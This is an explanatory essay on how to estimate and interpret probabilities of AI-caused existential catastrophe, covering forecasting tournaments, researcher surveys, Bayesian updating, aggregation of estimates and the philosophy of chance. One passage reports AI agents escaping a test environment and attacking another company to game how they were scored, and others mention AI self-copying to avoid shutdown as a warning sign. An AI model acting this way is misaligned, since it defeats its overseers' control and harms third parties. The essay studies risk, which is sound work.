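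The Olympiad result favours the experts' view of AI progress, since they gave the outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but it does little to support their higher estimate of extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 project already expected very powerful AI this century and still gave a low probability to catastrophe. Progress in AI capabilities would mostly not have changed either side's mind.

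A more direct test compares forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions over three years, a weak relationship could easily have been missed. For now, a good record on short-range questions is little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

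### Surveys and newer panels

Researchers answered a new round of the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in December 2024, and the research group AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

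AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. Of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, which is about 760 researchers, or 4% of the addresses. The survey therefore shows that hundreds of published AI researchers think the risk is at least one in ten, but it can't show that half of all AI researchers do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. People who expect AI to be powerful may think it either safe or dangerous, so it is unclear whether this would raise or lower the extinction figures.

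In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so one would expect the two dates to be close. Researchers' forecasts, like the public's, seem to depend on how the question is worded.

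*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a newer Delphi study of smaller disasters, in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of harm from AI. For 18 of the 24, they gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years if present trends continue. "Catastrophic" here meant something like a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. Such forecasts have the advantage that people will be able to check them.

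### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on figures like these. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can point to similar past cases, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. She can use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no theory covers future technology and how people will govern it. Or she can ask others to trust her judgment because of her record, but then the number is only a guess, and the record concerns other kinds of event. They don't object to academics or companies making such guesses, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people an explanation, and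 that a forecaster's estimate is not enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart on one common scoring rule, and a trillion on another. The numbers are so large because the two are forecasting different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Researchers could run a test of that size, but it wouldn't show whether someone who is good at forecasting lightning deaths is also good at forecasting extinction.

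Defenders of forecasting reply that people constantly make decisions about events with no close precedent. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd gave 34% on 15 December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, when some commentators were still denying that it would happen. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that unusual events can sometimes be forecast, but it is a weaker reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because countries have often invaded their neighbours and this question was settled within weeks.

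People can find contradictions in their numerical estimates even when nobody can score those estimates for accuracy. Suppose a sceptic gives AI extinction a probability of one in a million. He also gives a 1% chance that researchers will soon catch an AI system copying itself to avoid being shut down, and says that this would raise his estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. His overall probability of extinction must then be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times his original figure. At least one of his three numbers has to change, and he would not have noticed this if he had only called the risk "negligible".

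Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare "10%" should not decide a policy. But a government that does nothing because the figures are unreliable is betting that the risk is low enough to ignore, and it owes the public an explanation for that bet too.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments usually pay for accuracy, but no one would be left to collect for correctly predicting extinction, whether in a tournament or a bet. Metaculus asks people to answer its question on human extinction in good faith. Beard and colleagues mention a proposal to trade in something that would be valuable after a catastrophe, such as places in survival shelters. That might work for a disaster with survivors.

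*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. The organisers can score the forecasts within days, even for a question about 2100. If the teams can't communicate, and each expects the other to work hard and answer honestly, each team's best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer itself.

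Narayanan and Kapoor point out that teams may now have an easier strategy. The tournament's medians are public, so a team can guess that the other team will stay close to them. The method also rewards agreement, and agreement can't correct an error that everybody shares. The tournament participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. They may have had better judgment, or people with unusually high estimates may simply have overestimated how many others shared them.

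Readers can also mistake a prediction about opinions for a prediction about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of experts who regularly forecast developments in AI. The institute asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this figure as if it were the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected.

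Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that ordinary scoring rules also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster may play safe with a number from the top of her range. But that number doesn't give her the best expected score. If she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, she does best by reporting the average, about 15%. That is far above 0.1%, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability she should have given her uncertainty.

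### Can evidence without a catastrophe settle anything?

The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a more radical objection. Imagine two frameworks for thinking about AI, *D*, on which doom is the natural outcome, and *S*, on which safety is. Bayes' rule tells us how evidence *E* should change their relative odds:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

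The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If both frameworks predicted everything that has happened so far equally well, it equals 1 and the odds don't change. Two perfect reasoners, one starting with *D* and the other with *S*, would never agree, even after a thousand years of safe AI. Their probabilities of doom would reflect only where they started and give us no information about the world.

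Whether the ratio is 1 depends on what the frameworks predict. If *D* implies a 2% risk each year and *S* implies 0.01%, then each safe year counts slightly against *D*. Someone who starts with even odds would give *D* about 35% after thirty safe years, 12% after a hundred, and almost 0% after a thousand. The argument works only if *D* predicts almost no danger during the period observed, for instance because catastrophe will come suddenly once AI passes a level that it hasn't reached. Many people who worry about AI believe something like this, so they can't count quiet years for or against their view. Survival may also be weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, because however high the risk of extinction was, people can only look back on a past in which it didn't happen.

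Forecasts of disasters short of extinction can be checked, because people would survive to see the outcome. The Delphi panel gave each of 18 kinds of harm at least a 10% chance of happening within five years. If the harms were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least 85%. A sceptic who gave each harm 1% would put that chance at 17%. If five years passed without any of them, the evidence would favour the sceptic by a factor of more than five. The harms are not really independent, so the true factor is smaller, but still above 1. It is unclear how much a $100 billion accident should change estimates of extinction risk, since somebody might expect many such accidents and still think that people would always stop them from getting much worse.

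The essay replies that the two sides may read the same warning sign in opposite ways. If an AI system finds a large number of security holes in software, one person sees evidence that capabilities are growing faster than control, and another sees a timely scare that will lead to regulation. In a real case in July 2026, around 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. One could take this as evidence that AI systems will escape human control, or as an embarrassing failure that people noticed and investigated, after which the heads of two leading AI companies called for a slower pace.

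But according to the essay, evidence can move both sides if they agree in advance which observable event would matter and in which direction. The 2023 project had already identified one such event, a finding by an independent group by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would make the worried group less worried.

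The project expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is an average over both possible answers, so it can hide a large change from one of them. In an example the institute gives, a sceptic whose estimate is 1% thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. He would raise his estimate to 3.37% if it appeared and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. His expected estimate is still 1%, as it has to be, but seeing the sign would more than triple his estimate.

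Several signs can shift beliefs much further. Suppose each of three signs has an 80% chance of appearing under *D* and a 10% chance under *S*. Someone who starts with only 1% confidence in *D* would reach about 7% after seeing the first sign, 39% after the second and 84% after the third, provided the signs are independent. The difficulty is getting both sides to agree on the 80% and the 10% before anyone knows the result.

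The essay also objects that no test could establish the "permanent loss" of humanity's potential. Forecasters can avoid the problem by asking about extinction, or about a collapse that lasts for a stated period, though these questions don't cover every existential catastrophe.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose Priya gives a 30% probability of catastrophe and Sam gives 0.1%. There is more than one way to combine them. The ordinary average is 15%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 1.7%:

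$$\frac{0.30 + 0.001}{2} \approx 0.15 \qquad \sqrt{0.30 \times 0.001} \approx 0.017$$

The geometric mean has some appeal when people disagree by orders of magnitude, because it is about 17 times the lower estimate and the higher estimate is about 17 times it. But the geometric mean of their probabilities of survival, 70% and 99.9%, is 83.6%, which doesn't add up to 100% with the 1.7% for catastrophe. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead fixes this and gives a 2.0% probability of catastrophe, still far below the arithmetic mean of 15%.

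Someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs her own probability that the catastrophe will happen. If she thinks Priya's and Sam's figures are equally likely to be right, that probability is about 15%. Among 2,000 planets, half with a true risk of 30% and half with a true risk of 0.1%, about 301 would suffer a catastrophe, which is 15%. An insurer who relied on the geometric mean of the two risks, about 1.7%, would have set aside enough money for only about 35 catastrophes.

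She can give Sam's estimate more weight than Priya's. If she thinks Sam is nine times as likely to be right, her probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. Even at 99 to 1, it is about 0.4%, four times Sam's estimate. To end up near 0.1%, she has to be extremely confident that Priya is wrong. She may have good grounds for that, such as a clear mistake in Priya's reasoning, but it isn't enough that Sam is the more sensible of the two.

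Researchers usually report the median of a large group's forecasts. In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's on the questions that have been settled. But the median doesn't reflect how high the high estimates are. In the latest survey of AI researchers, it would have been 10% whether the most worried quarter said 25% or 100%. The mean of 18% is a better starting point for a decision if the person making it trusts all the respondents equally, though she would need to adjust it if she trusts some more than others.

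Multiplying the median estimates for each step also doesn't necessarily give the median estimate of the overall risk. Suppose three people put the probability that superintelligence arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability of extinction if it arrives at 1%, 20% and 50%. Multiplying the medians gives 50% × 20% = 10%. But multiplying each person's own two estimates gives 0.9%, 10% and 5%, and the median of those is 5%.

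None of these formulas prevents double counting. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 AI models the researchers' survey question. Their answer of about 10% shouldn't count as 241 more independent estimates, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included earlier surveys.

Sometimes the choice of formula makes no difference. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance called for the same response, since both were far too high. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.05%, Priya and Sam should both support it. If it is worth it only above 5%, they will disagree, and a government has to decide how far it trusts each of them. (There are also decision rules for people who think no such weights can be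 justified.)

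## How does a high probability differ from certainty?

Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe leaves humanity a 1% chance of avoiding one. It is tempting to round that down to nothing, and to treat 95% and 99% as two ways of saying the same thing. Odds show the difference better than percentages do. To turn a probability *p* into odds, divide it by the probability that the event won't happen, 1 − *p*:

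| Probability of catastrophe | Odds | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Moving from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by about five, as does moving from 50% to 84%. No row of the table could show certainty, because the odds would be 1 divided by 0.

### Why evidence can't change a certainty

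Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. Suppose researchers test a way of controlling advanced AI and get a result that is 50 times as likely if humanity will avoid catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who gave catastrophe a 95% probability should drop to about 28%, and someone who gave it 99% should drop to about 66%. Someone who was certain stays certain, because infinite odds divided by 50 are still infinite.

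Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is never to give a probability of 1 to anything that logic alone can't prove, or 0 to anything that logic can't rule out, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley wanted people to leave a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because people who gave it 0 would not change their minds even if an army of astronauts returned with samples.

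The rule also applies to sceptics. Yann LeCun can call the risk from AI "effectively zero" and still respond to evidence if he means a very small number rather than 0.

People also can't reach certainty by collecting evidence. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that this would take infinitely strong evidence. A person who starts at even odds and sees ten independent warning signs, each ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, should put the odds of catastrophe at ten billion to one. Five equally strong signs of safety would still lower those odds to 100,000 to one.

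### Saying "we will die"

A forecaster who assigns a 95% probability to human extinction might simply say "we will die". Whether she believes this depends on what belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines the Lockean thesis as the view that a person should believe a claim if and only if her credence in it is above a certain threshold. On this view, if the threshold is 90%, the forecaster should believe that humanity will go extinct.

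The thesis faces the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If the threshold for belief is 99%, you should believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but you know that one will.

Toby Ord's estimates can lead to a similar problem. If the threshold for belief is 85%, a person who accepts his estimates should believe that unaligned AI won't cause an existential catastrophe this century, because the probability that it won't is 90%. She should believe the same of every other threat on his list, since he rates them all as less likely to cause one. But she shouldn't believe that humanity will escape them all, because the probability of that is only 83%. She can avoid the problem by reasoning with the probabilities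 instead of the beliefs.

Even a justified belief may not be enough for a flat assertion. DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, considers someone who holds one of 20 million lottery tickets. Before she hears the result, she can say that her ticket has almost certainly lost, but it sounds wrong for her to say simply that it has lost, because she doesn't seem to know it. Yet people readily report a basketball result that they read in the newspaper, although a misprint is more likely than a lottery win.

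DeRose's explanation is that the ticket holder would believe she had lost even if she had won, whereas the newspaper would probably have reported it if the other team had won. By this test, "we will die" resembles the lottery claim, because a forecaster who relies on today's arguments would probably be just as convinced of it even if humanity were going to survive.

Many philosophers reject the rule that people should assert only what they know, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) notes. Mandelkern and Dorst (2021), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that people routinely make unhedged predictions on little evidence and that nothing is wrong with this. If Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each, a colleague asked who will win can naturally answer "It'll be Claire", though her chance is only 25%. Standards for assertion are especially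 low when people talk about the future, where everyone understands that nobody can be sure.

So the forecaster isn't necessarily breaking a rule of language. But if people can make a flat prediction when they think the probability is anywhere from 25% to 99%, her listeners can't tell which probability she means, and some will assume she claims to know. Mandelkern and Dorst agree that it sounds wrong to make a flat prediction and add "but I don't know that". A forecaster who would want to add those words to a prediction of extinction should say "95%" instead.

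### How a high figure is built

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work out the probability that AI will destroy humanity by listing the ways in which humanity might survive it:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
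- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. "Destroys" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and the period is a few thousand years. Writing *F*₁ to *F*₄ for the four failures, the probability is

$$P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2) \times P(F_4 \mid F_1, F_2, F_3)$$

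A pessimist who assigns each of the four failures a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A moderate optimist who uses 0.5 gets about 6%, and a strong optimist who uses 0.1 gets 0.01%. The pessimist's probability for each failure is nine times the strong optimist's, which makes the overall probability 6,561 times as high.

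For this method to give a 95% probability of catastrophe, each way of surviving must be about 98.7% likely to fail. For 99%, each must be about 99.75% likely to fail, which leaves it a 1 in 400 chance of working. Someone who quotes such a figure should be able to explain why a ban, for example, is so unlikely even if people see that scientific barriers won't save them.

Cappelen and colleagues challenge optimists in a similar way. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity still accepts a 20% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful. To keep the total risk at 5% or less, she must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work.

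The phrase "given that the earlier ones have happened" is needed to avoid the mistake Nate Silver made about Trump's nomination. Suppose humanity is equally likely to turn out careful or reckless, and each of four ways of surviving fails with a probability of 0.2 if humanity is careful and 0.8 if it is reckless. Each way then has an even chance of failing overall, and multiplying four even chances gives 6%. The correct probability that all four fail is ½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴, or about 21%, because if one way has failed, humanity is probably reckless and the others are more likely to fail too.

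An incomplete list of ways to survive has the opposite effect. If there is a fifth way that nobody has thought of, and it also fails nine times in ten, the pessimist's 66% falls to 59%. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a category for other survival stories, but doubt that this would vindicate the strong optimist.

They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each way of surviving between a 5% and a 25% chance, and report that his overall probability of catastrophe lies between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The error doesn't affect their argument, but it shows how easily even a four-step calculation can go wrong.

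### When the argument may be flawed

Errors like this are the subject of a paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who calculates a probability has really calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for the possibility that it is flawed. If *s* is the probability that the argument is sound, *r* the risk that it implies, and *q* the risk if it is flawed, her own probability of catastrophe should be

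$$s\,r + (1 - s)\,q$$

Possible flaws in a report are mainly a concern when its estimate is very low. For example, a report might put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster if it does. Her own probability should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

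The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe. A reader thinks the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and she would put the risk at 20% if it isn't. Her probability of catastrophe should be 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.832, or about 83%. This lowers the odds of catastrophe from 99:1 to about 5:1.

A single argument could bring this reader to 99% only if she trusted it almost completely. Even if the argument implied certain doom, she would need to think it 98.75% likely to be sound, and that much confidence is hard to justify when the argument is about technology that doesn't exist yet.

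Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's soundness in three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If the probabilities are 0.9 for the theory, 0.9 for the model and 0.99 for the calculations, the argument has about a 0.8 probability of being sound. The 0.99 may be too high. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

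If a second, independent argument also implies 99% and has an 80% chance of being sound, the probability that both arguments fail is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the risk when both fail is still 20%, the total rises to about 96%. But arguments for AI catastrophe often share premises, such as the claim that AI will become far more capable than people, and a mistake in a shared premise would make them fail together.

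### Does uncertainty always lower the estimate?

People who give high probabilities are often told to lower them because the future is too uncertain for such confidence. The formula shows that whether they should depends on what the risk would be if their argument were wrong, because doubt about the argument moves the estimate towards that figure. In the example it was 20%, so doubt lowered the estimate. If it had been 95%, the total would have been about 98%, barely below the argument's own 99%. Doubt about a reassuring argument can raise the estimate. If the argument implies a risk of 1%, the same 80% confidence in it and the same 20% risk otherwise give a total of 4.8%.

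The online essay *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* makes this point by distinguishing two kinds of project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Air travel succeeds by default, because several things usually have to go wrong together before a plane crashes. A new computer program fails by default, because after its writer fixes one bug, another still makes it crash. If a company's head of security thinks its system is insecure, telling him that he doesn't fully understand the system won't reassure him.

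The essay also describes how someone might reach an estimate of 90%. Nearly every scenario she imagines ends in extinction, so her model of the future gives 99%. She knows the model is probably wrong, but expects most technical surprises to be bad. Other surprises could help, such as stricter regulation or faster progress in safety research, and she gives these about 10% in total. Her 90% already allows for her uncertainty, so a critic who tells her to be less confident should say what she has missed.

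Readers of the essay replied that it assumes what sceptics deny. The main dispute is whether advanced AI is more like a passenger plane or an untested program. One reader compared the forecast to fears about a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. In that case, the uncertainty is reassuring because it is mostly about whether anyone can make the chemical at all.

Each side is right about a different doubt. Doubting that AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity should lower the estimate, and doubting that safety methods will work should raise it. The general complaint that the future is hard to predict is no reason to move the estimate in either direction. According to the essay, people have used that complaint against an estimate of about 10% as well as one of 90%, and it doesn't support any particular number.

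### Probable this century, certain eventually?

A risk that is modest in one century can become a near certainty over many. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were one in six in every century, the chance of avoiding one for ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 84%, and it would approach 100% over longer periods. It is therefore consistent to believe that humanity will probably avoid an existential catastrophe this century but will almost certainly suffer one eventually.

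The second half of that claim depends on the risk staying high. If the risk is one in six this century and then halves every century, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{12}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{24}\right)\cdots \approx 0.70$$

Humanity would then have about a 70% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, no matter how long the future lasts. Most of the risk would come in the first few centuries.

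A falling risk doesn't always leave a lasting chance of escaping catastrophe. If the risk falls more slowly, to one in twelve in the second century, one in eighteen in the third, one in twenty-four in the fourth and so on, the chance of having escaped is about 60% after ten centuries and 28% after a thousand, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. It levels off above zero only if the risks for all future centuries add up to a finite total. They add up to one third when the risk halves each century, but in the slower case the total grows without limit.

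The pessimist's 66% risk in *AI Survival Stories* would be only about 3.5% per century if it were spread evenly over three thousand years. The risk from AI is unlikely to be spread evenly, and most of it might fall in this century, but we can't infer that from the 66% alone.

"Humanity will die out eventually" is a much safer claim, but it isn't a forecast of existential catastrophe. (Nor does "certain eventually" mean that nothing anyone does could make a difference, which is fatalism.)

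### The last bullet

People also give too much weight to outcomes they consider certain, compared with outcomes that are only probable. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) call this the certainty effect in *Prospect Theory*. In an example they take from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, and you may pay to have one bullet removed. Most people would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. Either payment lowers the chance of death by one in six, but only the first guarantees survival.

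In The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011), the economist Steven Landsburg goes further. He argues that you should pay no more to remove both bullets from a gun that holds two than to remove one from a gun that holds four. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Removing both of two bullets from a six-chamber gun is worth the same as removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun, because both take the chance of death from one in three to zero.
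2. Now add a coin toss. On heads your captors shoot you at once, and on tails you play with the three-chamber gun. If they shoot you, you have no use for your money, so you should decide what to pay as if the coin will land tails. That makes the price the same as before.
3. With the coin toss, your chance of death is ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 4/6, and paying lowers it to 3/6. That is exactly what removing one bullet from a gun with four would do.

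Landsburg admits that he failed the test himself. The conclusion depends on assuming that money is worthless after death, which one can deny. A parent who wants to leave her savings to her children loses the payment whether she lives or dies, so she can reasonably pay more to remove both bullets. That reason would not apply to human extinction, which would leave no heirs.

The certainty effect can distort judgments about existential risk. A policy that cut the risk from 67% to 50% might seem pointless because humanity would still be in great danger, while one that cut it from 17% to zero would look like a triumph. Yet each would raise humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe by 17 percentage points.

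### Treating 1% as if it were 100%

Some people make the opposite mistake and treat a small probability as a certainty. In 2001, US Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. The journalist Ron Suskind called this the one percent doctrine, and people have since applied it to AI.

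The sensible idea behind the doctrine, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends, is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. The paper draws a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA against the launch. NASA should have listened even though the engineers had no large statistical trials to support them. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and even a 0.01% chance to 800,000.

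Those numbers are already large enough to justify serious precautions, and exaggerating them is unnecessary and leads to terrible decisions. Someone who treated a 1% risk of extinction as a certainty would accept a precaution that removed the risk but was certain to kill a billion people, since it would save the other seven billion. At the true probability, that precaution would kill more than twelve times as many people as it could be expected to save.

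The doctrine also fails when a precaution carries risks of its own. If a new technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and banning it has a 1% chance of starting a catastrophic war, the doctrine treats both catastrophes as certain and gives no way to choose between banning the technology and allowing it. It can't rank threats either, because it treats a 1% threat and a 10% threat as equally certain.

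The weaker principle, that high stakes lower the bar, also faces an objection. If tiny probabilities matter, someone could block almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people should consider the credibility of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for an estimate of 1% or 10%, but it leaves open what to do about a one in a billion chance of something even worse.

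## What does the probability mean if the future is already fixed, or still open?

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If it is true, a complete description of the world today, together with those laws, would imply whether an existential catastrophe happens this century. It is then hard to see what a forecaster's 20% probability measures.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic answer in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. Nothing would be uncertain to it, but people need probabilities because they know much less. On Laplace's view, the 20% describes how far the forecaster's limited evidence supports expecting a catastrophe.

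We already assign probabilities to settled events. If someone tosses a coin and covers it with her hand, you should give heads 50% even though the coin has landed. MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, notes that a strict determinist can take the same attitude to a coin that is still in the air. "It will either happen or it won't" is true of both heads and the catastrophe, but we can't infer from it how likely either one is.

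### Credence should follow known chance

If the world contains chances, there is more to probability than ignorance. Even someone who knew everything about a radium atom might be unable to say when it will decay. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, proposed a rule for such cases, which he called the Principal Principle. Let *C* be a reasonable person's initial credence, *A* an event, *X* the claim that the chance of *A* is *x*, and *E* her other evidence. Then

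$$C(A \mid X \text{ and } E) = x$$

Someone who is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should assign heads a probability of 50%, even if the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Those tosses are evidence about the coin's chance of landing heads, which she is already sure of. The rule applies only if her other evidence, *E*, is "admissible", meaning that it bears on how the toss turned out only by bearing on the chance. A reliable witness's report that the coin landed heads is inadmissible, so she should believe the witness instead of staying at 50%.

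If you don't know the chance of an event, your credence in it should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely you think each one is. In Lewis's example, you are 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%.

People can therefore reach 20% for a catastrophe in different ways:

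| What the forecaster believes about the chance | Her credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| It is certainly 20% | 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 |
| It is probably 5%, but there is a one in five probability that it is 80% | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20 |
| It is 0 or 1, because determinism is true, and 1 is the less likely | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

All three have the same reason to pay for a precaution today, but they should respond differently to research. Someone who is certain that the chance is 20% can learn nothing more about the outcome until events change that chance. The determinist should think that enough information about the present could move her estimate to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, although nobody may ever be able to collect it.

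Chances change as events unfold. Lewis describes a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might start at 42%, fall to 26% after some bad turns, and rise to 78% by 11:45. When she gets there at 11:49, her chance becomes 100% and stays there. The chance of a catastrophe could rise and fall in the same way over a century.

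### Can a deterministic world contain chances?

Lewis thought that a deterministic world has no chances other than 0 and 1. His Principal Principle requires a person's credence in an event to match its known chance, even if they also know the whole past and the laws of nature. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws imply everything that happens later, so anyone who knew them would give each future event a credence of 0 or 1. Its chance must therefore also be 0 or 1.

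In *Determinism and Chance*, Loewer (2001) replies that physicists seem to need chances other than 0 and 1 even in deterministic theories. Newton's laws allow an ice cube in warm water to grow if the particles start in exactly the right arrangement. Physicists explain why the ice melts by pointing out that such arrangements are extremely improbable. Loewer objects that this probability couldn't explain the melting if it only described a physicist's ignorance.

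Loewer's solution uses Lewis's own theory of laws. On that theory, the laws of nature belong to the true description of the world that best combines simplicity with informativeness. For example, a complete list of the results of a million coin tosses is informative but very long, while "independent tosses, each with a 50% chance of heads" is short and fits the results well. Loewer suggests that the best description of a deterministic world might include a probability distribution over the ways the universe could have begun. The probabilities would then be as objective as the laws, even though the universe began in only one way and everything since has followed from it.

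In *Deterministic Chance?*, Schaffer defends Lewis's conclusion by arguing that chance has to connect in the right way with credence, possibility, time, causation and the laws of nature, and that only chances of 0 and 1 can do so in a deterministic world. For example, if the ice has some chance of growing, it should be possible for it to grow, given the past and the laws. But if determinism is true and the ice is going to melt, the past and the laws rule out its growing.

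Glynn answers in *Deterministic Chance* (2009) that chances are relative to a level of description. The ice has a chance of exactly 1 of melting when described particle by particle, and very slightly below 1 when described as a piece of ice in warm water. The two chances are consistent, just as a town can be large for its county but small for its country.

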